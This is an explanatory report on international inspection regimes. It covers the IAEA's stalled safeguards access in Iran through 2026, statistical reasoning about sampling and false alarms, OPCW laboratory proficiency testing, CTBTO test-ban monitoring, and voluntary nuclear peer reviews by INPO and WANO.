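Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw its staff for their safety. Iran's refusal began on 2 July, when its president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi, the agency's director general, replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

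The agency still negotiated, and in Cairo on 9 September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed on procedures for notifying and carrying out inspections at all declared facilities. World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation* quotes an assurance that these steps did not amend either side's rights and obligations. So the two sides were settling how the agency would use rights it already had.

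Grossi told the Board that by 19 November inspectors had visited many of the facilities the strikes had missed (IAEA, 2025). The bombed sites remained closed. A day later the Board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement. Tehran blamed the resolution, but the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that Iranian officials had already called the deal void and that the agency had seen no steps to carry it out. The resolution probably ended an agreement that was already failing.

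The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped its work there a second time. It returned in June, but only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

Wider access briefly seemed possible that month. The agency's November report, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), describes a memorandum that President Trump and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed on 17 June. A final deal was to settle what would happen to the enriched uranium, with the IAEA supervising its dilution inside Iran. A week later, Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that inspections would go ahead. Trump declared the memorandum dead on 8 July. The agency kept announcing visits to a research reactor and a laboratory in Tehran, but Iran did not admit it to either.

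### The referral to the Security Council

The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council the day it found non-compliance, but waited almost fifteen months after such a finding to report Iran. The UK government's joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), lists five Board meetings, beginning with the one in June 2025, that ended without a report because members wanted to give Iran more time. The statute requires the Board to report non-compliance, but in practice this depended on governments being ready to do it.

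The IAEA Board voted on 9 September 2026 to refer Iran to the UN Security Council, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Russia, China and Niger voted against. The resolution reported Iran's earlier non-compliance, over the uranium traces. It also addressed the second dispute, over the closed sites, by recalling the Board's demand in June that Iran declare its remaining uranium and let inspectors verify it.

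Russia and China can veto Security Council sanctions, but they could not stop the Council from discussing Iran, because the veto does not apply to procedural questions. The Iranian newspaper Kayhan's *نشست شورای امنیت سازمان ملل در پی ارجاع پرونده ایران از آژانس* (2026) reports that they forced a vote on whether the Council should meet on 27 October and lost 11 to 2, with 2 abstentions. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Grossi told the meeting Iran was legally obliged to grant access.

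Council members also disagree about whether the Council's earlier resolutions on Iran still apply. Western governments hold that six of them, which require Iran to suspend enrichment, came back into force in September 2025. China argues that the Council's authority over the Iranian nuclear issue expired that October. The day after the referral, Massoud reported in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) that the two countries had also resisted reviving the committee that would oversee sanctions.

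Grossi told the Board in November that his inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter. His written report asked Iran for "incremental steps" towards their return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. An Iranian deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, had already ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's other conditions were met, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) reported. On 29 November the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

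### Continuity of knowledge

The IAEA's last figure for Iran's most sensitive uranium, enriched up to 60%, is 440.9 kg as of 13 June 2025. The agency had verified 432.9 kg of this and estimated the remaining 8 kg from declarations and the plants' past operation. Iran's enriched uranium of all levels totalled 9,874.9 kg. The agency says it can no longer give the stock's current size, composition or whereabouts.

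*Continuity of knowledge* is the agency's term for an unbroken record of material it has already measured. Inspectors weigh a container and analyse its contents once, then seal it or put it in view of a camera. If the seal is intact at the next visit, they can rely on the earlier measurement. For a whole plant, they take the last verified stock, add what has come in or been produced, and subtract what has left or been used up. The result is reliable only if they have good evidence for each change.

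Access to monitoring equipment matters as much as access to the uranium. Crisis Group describes an earlier dispute in which Grossi told the Board that he was losing confidence in the record because Iran would not let the agency reach its own equipment.

A gap in the record does not prove that anything is missing. If the inspectors return, they can measure the uranium they find, but they would have to explain any difference from the old figure. Murphy reports that, by an IAEA measure, 440.9 kg of uranium would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. A shortfall of a tenth would therefore be enough for one weapon. Iran might say that the missing uranium lay under rubble or had escaped when bombs broke its containers, and the agency might be unable to disprove this. The agency has to test more such explanations the longer the gap lasts.

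Satellite images can provide only some of the information lost when a state refuses inspections. Early in 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20% and 60%. The images gave the agency a reason to ask for a visit, but they could not show what the vehicles carried.

The agency knows even less about Iran's fourth enrichment plant, also at Isfahan. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and inspectors were due there the next day, but the bombing began first. Inspectors have never seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is.

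### The arguments over access

The Western powers argue that no technical or nuclear safety problem prevents visits to the damaged plants. The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), another statement with the same three partners, cites the agency for this view and adds that Iran's obligations are not negotiable. In Murphy's account of the November meeting, the same four governments accused Iran of "stonewalling".

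Iran says this confuses cause and effect. Its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, argues in Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) that blaming Iran for the breakdown means blaming the victim instead of the aggressor. The legal version of the argument is in a diplomatic note published in Mehr News Agency's *ايران* (2026). According to the note, the safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime, and American and Israeli attacks and threats have severely affected its implementation.

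Iran also fears that inspections would help its enemies. The note says Grossi's public remarks give material to people with hostile intentions. *روس اور چین نے ایران کا جوہری کیس سلامتی کونسل میں بھیجنے* (2026), from ABNA, another Iranian agency, repeats a suspicion that Western governments want the damage inspected so they can plan more effective strikes. ABNA does not say who holds this view or give evidence for it.

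The fear is reasonable even if the agency behaves perfectly. The Board has asked Grossi to include the locations and quantities of Iran's uranium in his reports. The United States sits on the Board, has bombed Iran's plants twice and was still threatening to do so again in November. American intelligence also exploited UN inspections in Iraq in the 1990s. A finding that the plants are safe for inspectors to enter does not reduce the danger to Iran from what they report.

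But the security argument does not fit Iran's choices well. Iran reported attacks on the Bushehr site in March and April 2026, and satellite pictures confirmed damage about 350 metres from the reactor, yet inspectors were back there by 1 June. Iran still kept them out of ten other declared facilities that the 2025 strikes had missed. Inspectors can learn little about enrichment at Bushehr, a power station that Russia built and fuels, which may explain the exception better than safety does.

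The weakest part of Iran's case is its failure to report. Its agreement requires a special report "without delay" when an unusual incident may have caused a loss of nuclear material. The rule makes no exception for bombing, and Iran could comply without opening any site. The IAEA reminded Iran of this duty in November 2025 and later offered to examine the fourth enrichment plant's design in Tehran instead of at the plant. By November 2026 Iran had reported nothing on any facility except Bushehr. A report giving locations might help someone choose targets, but Iran could have offered a partial report or asked for limits on who could read it.

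### What the breach changes

The Board could act in both cases without proof of diversion because it found that the agency was "not able to verify" that nothing had been diverted. Israel never joined the NPT, so it does not break a safeguards agreement by keeping inspectors out of its reactor at Dimona, and the Board cannot make an equivalent finding.

A formal breach also forces the host to argue in legal terms. Iran has explained its refusal in letters and notes, and it told the agency in February 2026 that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Other governments can judge these claims for themselves. Twenty-three members of the Board, many of which had no part in the war, were evidently unconvinced.

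The agency does not control how governments use its findings. In 1993 and 1994, its finding on North Korea supported an American push for sanctions, and then a bargain. In 2025, the Board's finding on Iran came one day before Israel's attack. The finding did not authorise the use of force, and Grossi has said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but the timing made it easier for Iranian media to accuse him of preparing the way for the attack. If states come to expect that such findings will lead to attacks, they will have less reason to give inspectors evidence that could support a finding against them.

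The efforts to get inspectors back in all relied on negotiation. The Agreed Framework rewarded North Korea for a freeze, the Cairo agreement accommodated Iran's security concerns, and the memorandum of June 2026 tied supervision to a wider peace. Each offered a state something in connection with access it already owed, so other governments may hold out for similar terms. The safeguards agreements still shaped these deals. North Korea promised eventual full compliance with its agreement, and the Cairo text left Iran's obligations unchanged, so neither state gained a permanent release from inspections by letting some resume.

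## Proving technical competence: sampling, laboratories and nuclear test monitoring

The IAEA's case against North Korea in 1992 depended on samples that most governments never handled. To decide whether to believe the results from such samples, a government needs to know roughly what the inspectors' detection probability and false alarm rate are. An inspection body can estimate both and publish much of the evidence behind its estimates.

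### How many items to inspect

A store may hold hundreds of sealed canisters, and inspectors rarely have time to open them all. They open a random sample instead, and make it large enough that they would probably catch a cheating host. A standard formula for the sample size is:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

N is the number of items in the store, and d is the number the host has tampered with. β (beta) is the chance the inspectors accept of missing every tampered item, so the detection probability is 1 − β. The result, n, is the number of items to inspect.

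If inspectors check n of the N items, they have a 1 − n/N chance of missing any given tampered item. The chance that they miss all d tampered items is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

In a hypothetical store of 200 canisters, each holding 0.8 kg of plutonium, a host that empties ten gets 8 kg, enough for one bomb by the IAEA's measure. If inspectors accept a 10% chance of missing all ten, the number of canisters they need to open is 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/10)), or just over 41, which they round up to 42. Opening about a fifth of the canisters therefore gives them a 90% chance of finding at least one empty canister.

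The formula slightly overestimates the number of inspections needed because it treats the chances of missing each of the ten tampered canisters as independent. Each tampered canister outside the sample leaves fewer uninspected places for the others, so the others are more likely to be inspected. The exact chance of missing all ten with 42 inspections is about 9%, and 41 would have been enough. Krieger and Burr, who both work at the IAEA, note in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the agency also bases its sample sizes on an approximation to the exact formula.

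Inspectors do not know how many items a host has tampered with, so they have to assume a value for d. According to Krieger and Burr, the agency measures its performance against a host that has tampered with enough items to obtain a bomb's worth of material. Sampling is efficient only when the host has to tamper with many items to get that much. If a single canister held enough for a bomb, d would be 1, and the inspectors would have to open 180 of the 200 for the same 90% chance.

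A careful host could instead remove a tenth of the plutonium from each of 100 canisters, which would again give it 8 kg. With d at 100, the formula requires only five inspections, but the inspectors must now notice that a canister is 10% short. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the agency combines several methods to deal with this. Inspectors first look for missing items. They then weigh some items and measure their radiation without opening them, with an uncertainty of 1–10%. From a few, they take material for chemical analysis, which reduces the uncertainty to 0.1–1%. They need all the methods because they cannot know which strategy the host has chosen.

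If an unreliable instrument let inspectors recognise a tampered canister only 80% of the time, their chance of missing all ten in 42 inspections would rise from about 9% to about 16%. The formula also assumes that the host cannot predict which items will be inspected and that the list of items is complete, since N does not include items in an undeclared store.

### What an alarm is worth

The earlier example of 1,000 hosts showed how false alarms can outnumber true ones. The same calculation works for a single host if a government starts from its own prior estimate of the chance that the host is cheating. If p is this estimate, D the detection probability and F the false alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is true is:

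pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

Suppose a government puts the chance of a violation at 5% and the inspectors detect 90% of violations. If their false alarm rate is 5%, the chance that an alarm is true is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.0475), or about 49%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5% raises that chance to about 90%. Keeping the false alarm rate at 5% and raising the detection probability from 90% to 99% raises it only to 51%.

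The same alarm means different things to the host's friends and to its enemies, because they start with different suspicions. These numbers are also illustrative and assume 90% detection:

| Prior estimate of a violation | Chance an alarm is true, 5% false alarms | Chance an alarm is true, 0.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (an ally of the host) | 15% | 65% |
| 5% (a neutral state) | 49% | 90% |
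| 20% (a rival) | 82% | 98% |

A report from the worse inspectorate nearly convinces the rival, but the ally can reasonably dismiss it. All three governments think a violation is more likely than not when the report comes from the better inspectorate. A low false alarm rate therefore matters most when an inspectorate has to persuade states that disagree about the host.

The risk of a false alarm also grows with each measurement in an inspection. If each measurement had a 1% chance of a false alarm, inspectors who measured 42 correctly declared canisters would have a 34% chance of at least one. They need to repeat a suspicious measurement, preferably by another method, before they report it. The IAEA's advisers saw this problem early. When they tried to define the purpose of safeguards in numbers, the probability of a false alarm was one of four terms they listed to quantify, according to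 the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center.

Both rates are hard to measure during real inspections, because nobody can be sure which hosts were honest. The usual solution is to test inspectors and laboratories on samples whose contents the organisers know.

### How chemical laboratories qualify

When the OPCW cannot determine on site what a sample contains, it relies on national laboratories, using only those it has *designated* after repeated tests. In each test, one laboratory adds chemicals to samples of a material such as soil or water, and another marks the participants' answers. The participants do not know what the samples contain. Each participant receives two sets of a sample, a control, and a blank of the same material without the added chemicals (Atas, 2026).

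The basic marking rules date from OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997). A laboratory must report within 15 calendar days of receiving the samples. It must identify each chemical by at least two techniques that give consistent results, and supply the supporting data. The added chemicals make up at least one to ten parts per million of the sample. A laboratory gains one point for each chemical it identifies correctly and loses one for each it misses.

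A laboratory fails the whole test if it reports a false positive, meaning a chemical that was not in the sample and could not have formed there. The OPCW thus penalises a false positive much more heavily than a missed chemical, which makes sense because its findings may support an accusation against a government.

The marks are converted to letter grades. In the test that ended in March 2026, laboratories had to identify and document seven chemicals that the organisers had added. OPCW (2026) lists the results of the 25 laboratories that took the test for a grade. Twelve received an A for identifying and documenting all seven chemicals, eight a B for six of the seven, three a C and two a D. A Hungarian military laboratory reported all seven correctly but received a D because its data were insufficient for each of them.

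To be designated, a laboratory needs three As, or two As and a B, in its last three tests, according to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026). It must also hold outside accreditation for this kind of analysis, and normally has to take a test every calendar year. If it fails, the OPCW can suspend it or withdraw its designation, and in either case stops sending it real samples. In March 2026 the OPCW had 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries, four of them suspended. The suspended laboratories are presumably those in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, the only four to have received a C or D since 2023.

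Laboratories must qualify separately to analyse blood and urine from possible victims. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (2024) lists 18 laboratories in 14 countries. Each needs two As, or an A and a B, in its last two tests, and a single C is enough for suspension. For biological toxins such as ricin, the OPCW has so far held only voluntary trials. The second ended in March 2026, and OPCW (2026) describes it as a step towards an official test.

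The grades suggest that the tests are hard and that the OPCW is willing to fail laboratories from influential countries. The tests have been hard from the beginning. In the sixth test, 24 laboratories took part, and OPCW (2000) reports that three could not be scored because of false positives or irrelevant results. None of the 20 scored laboratories found and properly documented every added chemical. The twelve A grades in 2026 do not prove that laboratories have improved since then, because the chemicals and the participants were different.

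New laboratories can take the test for practice, without a grade. In 2022 a Moroccan police laboratory on a trial run reported seven chemicals that were not in the samples, and an Indian customs laboratory taking the graded test failed because it missed the deadline (OPCW, 2022). Any laboratory that makes an error must explain the cause and the remedy before taking the next test.

None of the 25 graded laboratories failed the 2026 test, so none reported a false positive. But one test cannot establish that the false positive rate is very low. Even if the true rate were 11%, all 25 laboratories would still avoid a false positive about one time in twenty. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.5% would take about 600 consecutive results without a false positive. A programme that has run 58 tests can collect that many results, which is a good reason to keep testing laboratories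 that already perform well.

The tests have another limit, which more testing would not remove. A laboratory knows when it is being tested, so the grade shows what its staff can do at their best, but not whether they would report honestly if the evidence incriminated their own government.

### Split samples and the IAEA's laboratories

Splitting samples between laboratories helps the host state check the inspectors' results. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex, at least two designated laboratories must analyse any sample that leaves the site. The host may also keep part of every sample or take a duplicate for its own chemists to analyse. If they disagree with the inspectors, other governments can ask to see both sets of data.

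A second laboratory can make a finding much more convincing. In the illustration above, one alarm with a 5% false alarm rate raised a neutral government's estimate from 5% to 49%. A second alarm from an equally good laboratory would raise it to about 94%, but only if the two laboratories make their errors independently. If someone contaminated the sample before the inspectors divided it, both would get the same wrong answer. For this reason, inspectors seal samples and record everyone who handles them, and the OPCW also tests laboratories on this *chain of custody*, according to its *Designated Laboratories*.

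Laboratories in the United States, Russia, China and Iran all received A grades in the same test in 2026, so each of these governments has chemists who can judge a disputed analysis. But the OPCW does not disclose which laboratories worked on a particular case. This secrecy protects the laboratories from pressure, but a sceptical government has to trust the OPCW's choice.

The IAEA has its own laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and a network of qualified laboratories in member states. They analyse material from nuclear plants and dust that inspectors wipe from surfaces. INFCIRC/153, the template for safeguards agreements, lets inspectors watch an operator take samples and lets them obtain duplicates, so the agency can repeat the plant's analyses.

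Nuclear safeguards need unusually precise laboratories because nuclear plants handle so much material. At a plant that processed 800 kg of plutonium a year, a consistent measurement error of 1% would amount to 8 kg, so an operator could divert a bomb's worth each year and blame the measurements. An error of 0.1% would amount to less than a kilogram.

### Three inspections or seven

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground far beyond the borders of the country that sets it off. Other states can therefore look for one without entering that country, and they did so for decades before any treaty gave them a right to inspect.

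By early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Inspectors would therefore have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, while the United States wanted seven. According to an article in War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government would tolerate, not figures from seismologists. Every visit was also an opportunity for espionage.

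Suppose that instruments left 70 tremors unexplained in a year, an invented figure, and that one was a nuclear test. Inspectors choosing sites at random would have a 4% chance of finding it with three visits and a 10% chance with seven. The example shows that the gap between the offers of three and seven visits mattered less than the number of unexplained tremors. Better seismology would have helped more than four extra visits, either by shortening the list or by helping inspectors decide where to go first.

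The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the talks did not produce a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It left out underground tests, the only kind that would have needed intrusive inspections.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could pool their seismic data. Governments nominated its members, most of them seismologists, but gave the group no mandate to negotiate a ban. It could therefore keep working when the diplomats had nothing to discuss.

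The group tested its designs in three large trials. In 1984 national centres exchanged mainly simple measurements, such as when waves arrived at each station. In 1991 they also exchanged the recordings themselves, so analysts in one country could check a reading from another. A third trial began in 1995 with a prototype international data centre near Washington and was still running while diplomats negotiated the treaty that would make the system permanent. States could therefore see what the network detected, and where it failed, before they had to commit to it.

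Hall (2026) writes in *30 years later* that the negotiations began in January 1994, after the UN General Assembly voted unanimously for them. By then the experts had been at work for nearly 18 years. It is uncertain how much credit they deserve for the treaty. Hall links the talks' progress to the indefinite extension of the NPT in 1995 and to arms agreements between Washington and Moscow, neither of which depended on seismology. The experts' work probably did more to settle how states would monitor a ban than to persuade them to agree to one.

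Technical agreement did not produce political agreement either. The Geneva conference worked by consensus, and its talks ended in August 1996 without reaching one. Supporters took the text to the General Assembly instead, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature that September.

### A working network without a treaty in force

The test-ban treaty enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine have not. AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) lists them. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

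The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) operates anyway, as a preparatory commission in Vienna funded by the signatory states. Its main task is to build and run the International Monitoring System, which uses four technologies. Seismic stations record waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations listen for sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations pick up very low-pitched sound in the air. Radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear. In February 2026, 307 of the planned 337 facilities were certified, according to CTBTO (2026). CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* reports that repairing one station gave the network full hydroacoustic coverage for the first time.

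The clearest test of the system has been North Korea, which carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. *Less testing was a choice. So is the future* (Floyd, 2026), by the CTBTO's executive secretary, reports that the network detected every test North Korea declared, including the smallest. This is good evidence, but the sample is small, and a network that detected only 61% of such explosions would still have a one-in-twenty chance of detecting all six. Analysts can also check the stations' sensitivity against the much larger number of earthquakes they record.

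The record is also biased, because North Korea announced its tests. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports no known major failures of the monitoring system, but if a state had secretly carried out a much smaller explosion and the network had missed it, that failure would not be known.

The CTBTO's monitoring network was designed to detect explosions equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT anywhere in the world. The threshold is now about 500 tonnes, a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb, Robert Floyd told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in November 2026. He expects it to fall further but says the system will never detect explosions close to zero. The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, a "zero-yield" understanding that the CTBTO's panel of senior advisers restated in CTBTO (2019) after reports of very small tests. It therefore covers explosions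 below about 500 tonnes, which the network cannot reliably detect.

States evidently value the data. Russia hosts 32 of the 337 facilities and completed its last one in December 2023, shortly after revoking its ratification. According to Kommersant, it still operates its stations and sends their data to Vienna, where all signatories can use them. Floyd said there were 188 signatories by November 2026. Governments also use the recordings for earthquake monitoring and tsunami warnings, so they benefit from the money they spend even in years without a nuclear test.

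The legal mandate also accounts for part of this. The signatories approved a treaty text that describes the monitoring network, and they created the preparatory commission by a formal decision, so the CTBTO has a mandate to build and operate the network, but not to carry out inspections. Competence explains why states have kept paying for the network and contributing to it for thirty years, even though the treaty's strongest legal obligations have never taken effect.

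### The alleged Chinese test

A dispute over a tremor in western China showed what the network could contribute below its threshold. The United States had voiced concerns about Russian and Chinese testing since 2019, according to AP, and in late 2025 President Trump accused both countries of testing. He said he had told the Pentagon to start testing "on an equal basis". The Russian portal Mail.ru reports that his energy secretary, Chris Wright, later said this did not mean underground nuclear tests. The Kremlin replied that neither Russia nor China was testing.

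On 6 February 2026 a senior American official, Thomas DiNanno, made the charge more specific, saying that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. According to NDTV, he said the Chinese army had used *decoupling*, a way of muffling the seismic signal of an underground explosion, usually by setting off the device in a large cavity. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that China denied the charge and that a spokesman urged Washington to renew its own commitment to the testing moratorium.

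Floyd responded the same day. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) reports him as saying that the network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test on the alleged date, and that later analysis had not changed this.

On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, a State Department official, said that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 450 miles away at the Lop Nur test site. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything other than a single explosion, according to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) notes that the station belongs to the CTBTO's network.

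In a second statement, CTBTO confirmed that the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 UTC. Both were far below the 500-tonne threshold, and the organisation could not assess their cause with confidence from these data alone. The coordinates it gave are about 60 km apart, which does not fit well with a single explosion but does not rule one out, because location estimates for such weak tremors can be far off.

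The two statements are compatible. The first did not clear China, though a reader could easily have thought it did. The network would probably miss an explosion of a few tonnes. In terms of the formula for alarms, finding no test is therefore almost equally likely whether or not such an explosion took place, and should hardly change a government's opinion. The first statement would have been clearer if it had included the detection limit, because readers would then have known how large an explosion the network could have missed.

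The network nevertheless narrowed the dispute. The American case relied on one of the network's stations, and the CTBTO confirmed the time and the small size of the events. The disagreement was over what caused them. More careful analysis of the same recordings may never settle that, so someone would have to examine the ground.

### Rehearsing on-site inspections

If consultations fail to explain a suspicious event, the test-ban treaty allows a member to request an on-site inspection of up to 1,000 square kilometres. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty organisation's Executive Council would have to approve it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless a large majority stops it, so the test-ban procedure would be much easier to block. A compact area of 1,000 square kilometres would also be too small to include both locations the CTBTO gave for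 the events of 2020.

These rules apply only after the treaty enters into force, but the CTBTO already rehearses them. It held large field exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, and scheduled a third in Namibia from 10 October to 20 November 2026, according to CTBTO (2025). Open Nuclear Network's *Federica Petrucci Co-Authored a CTBTO Research Fellowship Paper* reports that a review of the first two exercises recommended better logistics and data integration for the third.

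The Namibian exercise resembled a laboratory's proficiency test on a much larger scale. A group of experts wrote a scenario and hid physical evidence in the landscape, without using any nuclear material. One team then searched for the evidence as inspectors, while others played the host state and the governments that had asked for the inspection. Floyd told Kommersant that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part, including some from Russia. New Era's *Namibia to support global nuclear test verification efforts* (2025) reported that about 150 tonnes of equipment would be flown in.

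Such an exercise can show whether inspectors find what the organisers have hidden and whether their instruments work in a desert. It shows less about how a real host would behave, because Namibia volunteered and the people who played the inspected state had no secrets to protect and no reason to obstruct inspectors the way Iran has.

The CTBTO can therefore send a trained international team to a country that invites it, but it could not send one to Lop Nur when the United States made its accusation against China. Both countries are among the nine that must still ratify the treaty before its inspection procedure can take effect.

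## Inspections by invitation

Companies and governments regularly invite inspectors whom no treaty obliges them to admit. They do so when the inspectors bring something they want, such as expert advice, cheaper insurance or foreign aid, and when they can control the findings. A host can do this by keeping the report confidential, helping to write it or limiting what the inspectors see.

Most visits of this kind are *peer reviews*, examinations by practitioners from comparable organisations. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), the IAEA and the World Health Organization (WHO) each run a large scheme:

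| | WANO peer review | IAEA operational safety mission | WHO joint external evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | The plant's operator, which must host reviews as a WANO member | The government | The government |
| Who chooses the team | WANO, mostly from other operators' staff | The IAEA, from its own staff and foreign experts | WHO, from foreign experts and other international bodies |
| What the team examines | How staff run and manage the plant | Operational safety, against IAEA standards | Preparedness for epidemics and other health emergencies |
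| Who sees the report | The operator and WANO's regional centres | The host, its regulator and the IAEA for 90 days, then anyone unless the host objects | Anyone, once WHO publishes it |
| What follows | A second visit after about two years | A second visit after about 18 months, if the host invites one | A national plan to fill the gaps, often with foreign money |

### How American reactor operators police each other

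WANO copied much of its method from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American electricity companies founded in December 1979. A reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had partly melted that March, and the companies understood that another accident at any company's plant could turn the public against them all.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for offshore drilling, and describes INPO inspection teams of about 20 members. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third come from other companies for that one inspection. They study the plant's data for two weeks and then spend two weeks on site, where they watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. INPO pays salaries comparable to the industry's,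 so it has avoided the lack of expertise common among government inspectors.

INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. When the Commission wrote, 26 companies ran 66 sites. About 40% of grades were 1s and 10–15% were 3s or 4s, which would be roughly seven to ten sites. A 5 triggers a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. Once a year INPO's president gathers the companies' chief executives in a private room and reveals every site's grade. An executive whose site gets a 4 has to explain it to the others on the spot. At the larger conference dinner, INPO names only the sites with a 1.

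Sites with top grades pay less for insurance against damage. American nuclear companies buy this insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that they own together, so each of them helps to pay for the others' accidents. A company that leaves INPO must show NEIL how it will get equivalent oversight, and according to the Commission no company had ever tried.

The insurer's access to INPO's work seems to have grown. In the Commission's account, NEIL could read the grades at INPO's office but received no copies. In May 2026, the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published its *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which includes INPO's own description of its work. INPO states there that its members have instructed it to make copies of its evaluation reports available to NEIL, but the public still cannot read them.

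INPO lacked this influence at first. Some members challenged it in its first five years, according to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington research institute. A review by senior executives then gave it more authority. Today, if a company ignores INPO's findings, INPO can take the matter to the company's board and eventually suspend the company's membership.

### What happened at Peach Bottom

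INPO's reputation for toughness comes largely from its dealings with one plant, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including employees asleep at work. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not satisfy them, and they responded with more inspections, meetings and letters. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down. When the company submitted a plan to restart it, a panel INPO had convened condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

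The case shows how much voluntary inspectors can achieve with the law's help. INPO supplied much of the evidence and the criticism, but a regulator with statutory powers ordered the reactors to stop. The two are still linked. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but if it learns that a company has broken federal rules without reporting it, INPO makes sure that the NRC finds out. An operator that chooses not to hear about its failings from colleagues can therefore expect to hear about them later from the government.

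American plants have improved a great deal since INPO began. The Commission credits INPO with part of the improvement, including fewer automatic emergency shutdowns. But federal regulation also changed after Three Mile Island, and every American operator joined INPO, so there are no similar plants outside it for comparison.

Some newcomers to the industry are less interested. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that only one of nine companies in a US government programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit. INPO told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs a plant about $10 million, but avoiding that cost is little incentive for a company that has no plant yet. Camacho expects insurers to add pressure once these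 companies build reactors, because insurers use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a plant and at what price.

### Peer reviews after Chernobyl and Fukushima

Nuclear operators founded WANO in Moscow in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl accident. It began peer reviews as a voluntary trial in 1991. *Reflections on the WANO peer review process* reports that half of the world's nuclear plants had hosted one by early 2000. WANO later made hosting reviews a condition of membership, so an operator now agrees to be reviewed when it joins and arranges the date of each review.

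Alexey Kovynev, a former shift supervisor at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, took part in a WANO review and describes the process in Nuclear Engineering International. The team leader has held a post at about the level of plant manager. The other reviewers, of whom there are up to 25, each have at least five years in the industry. Whenever possible, at least one reviewer comes from each of WANO's four regions. The plant sends the team its procedures, performance figures and analyses of past events about six months before the review.

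The reviewers spend at least ten long working days on site. They watch staff at work, interview them, read documents and meet daily to compare notes. Before they leave, they go through their factual findings with the plant's managers, who can dispute them, and present the main weaknesses to the chief executive in person. One of their rules is that they are partners, not inspectors.

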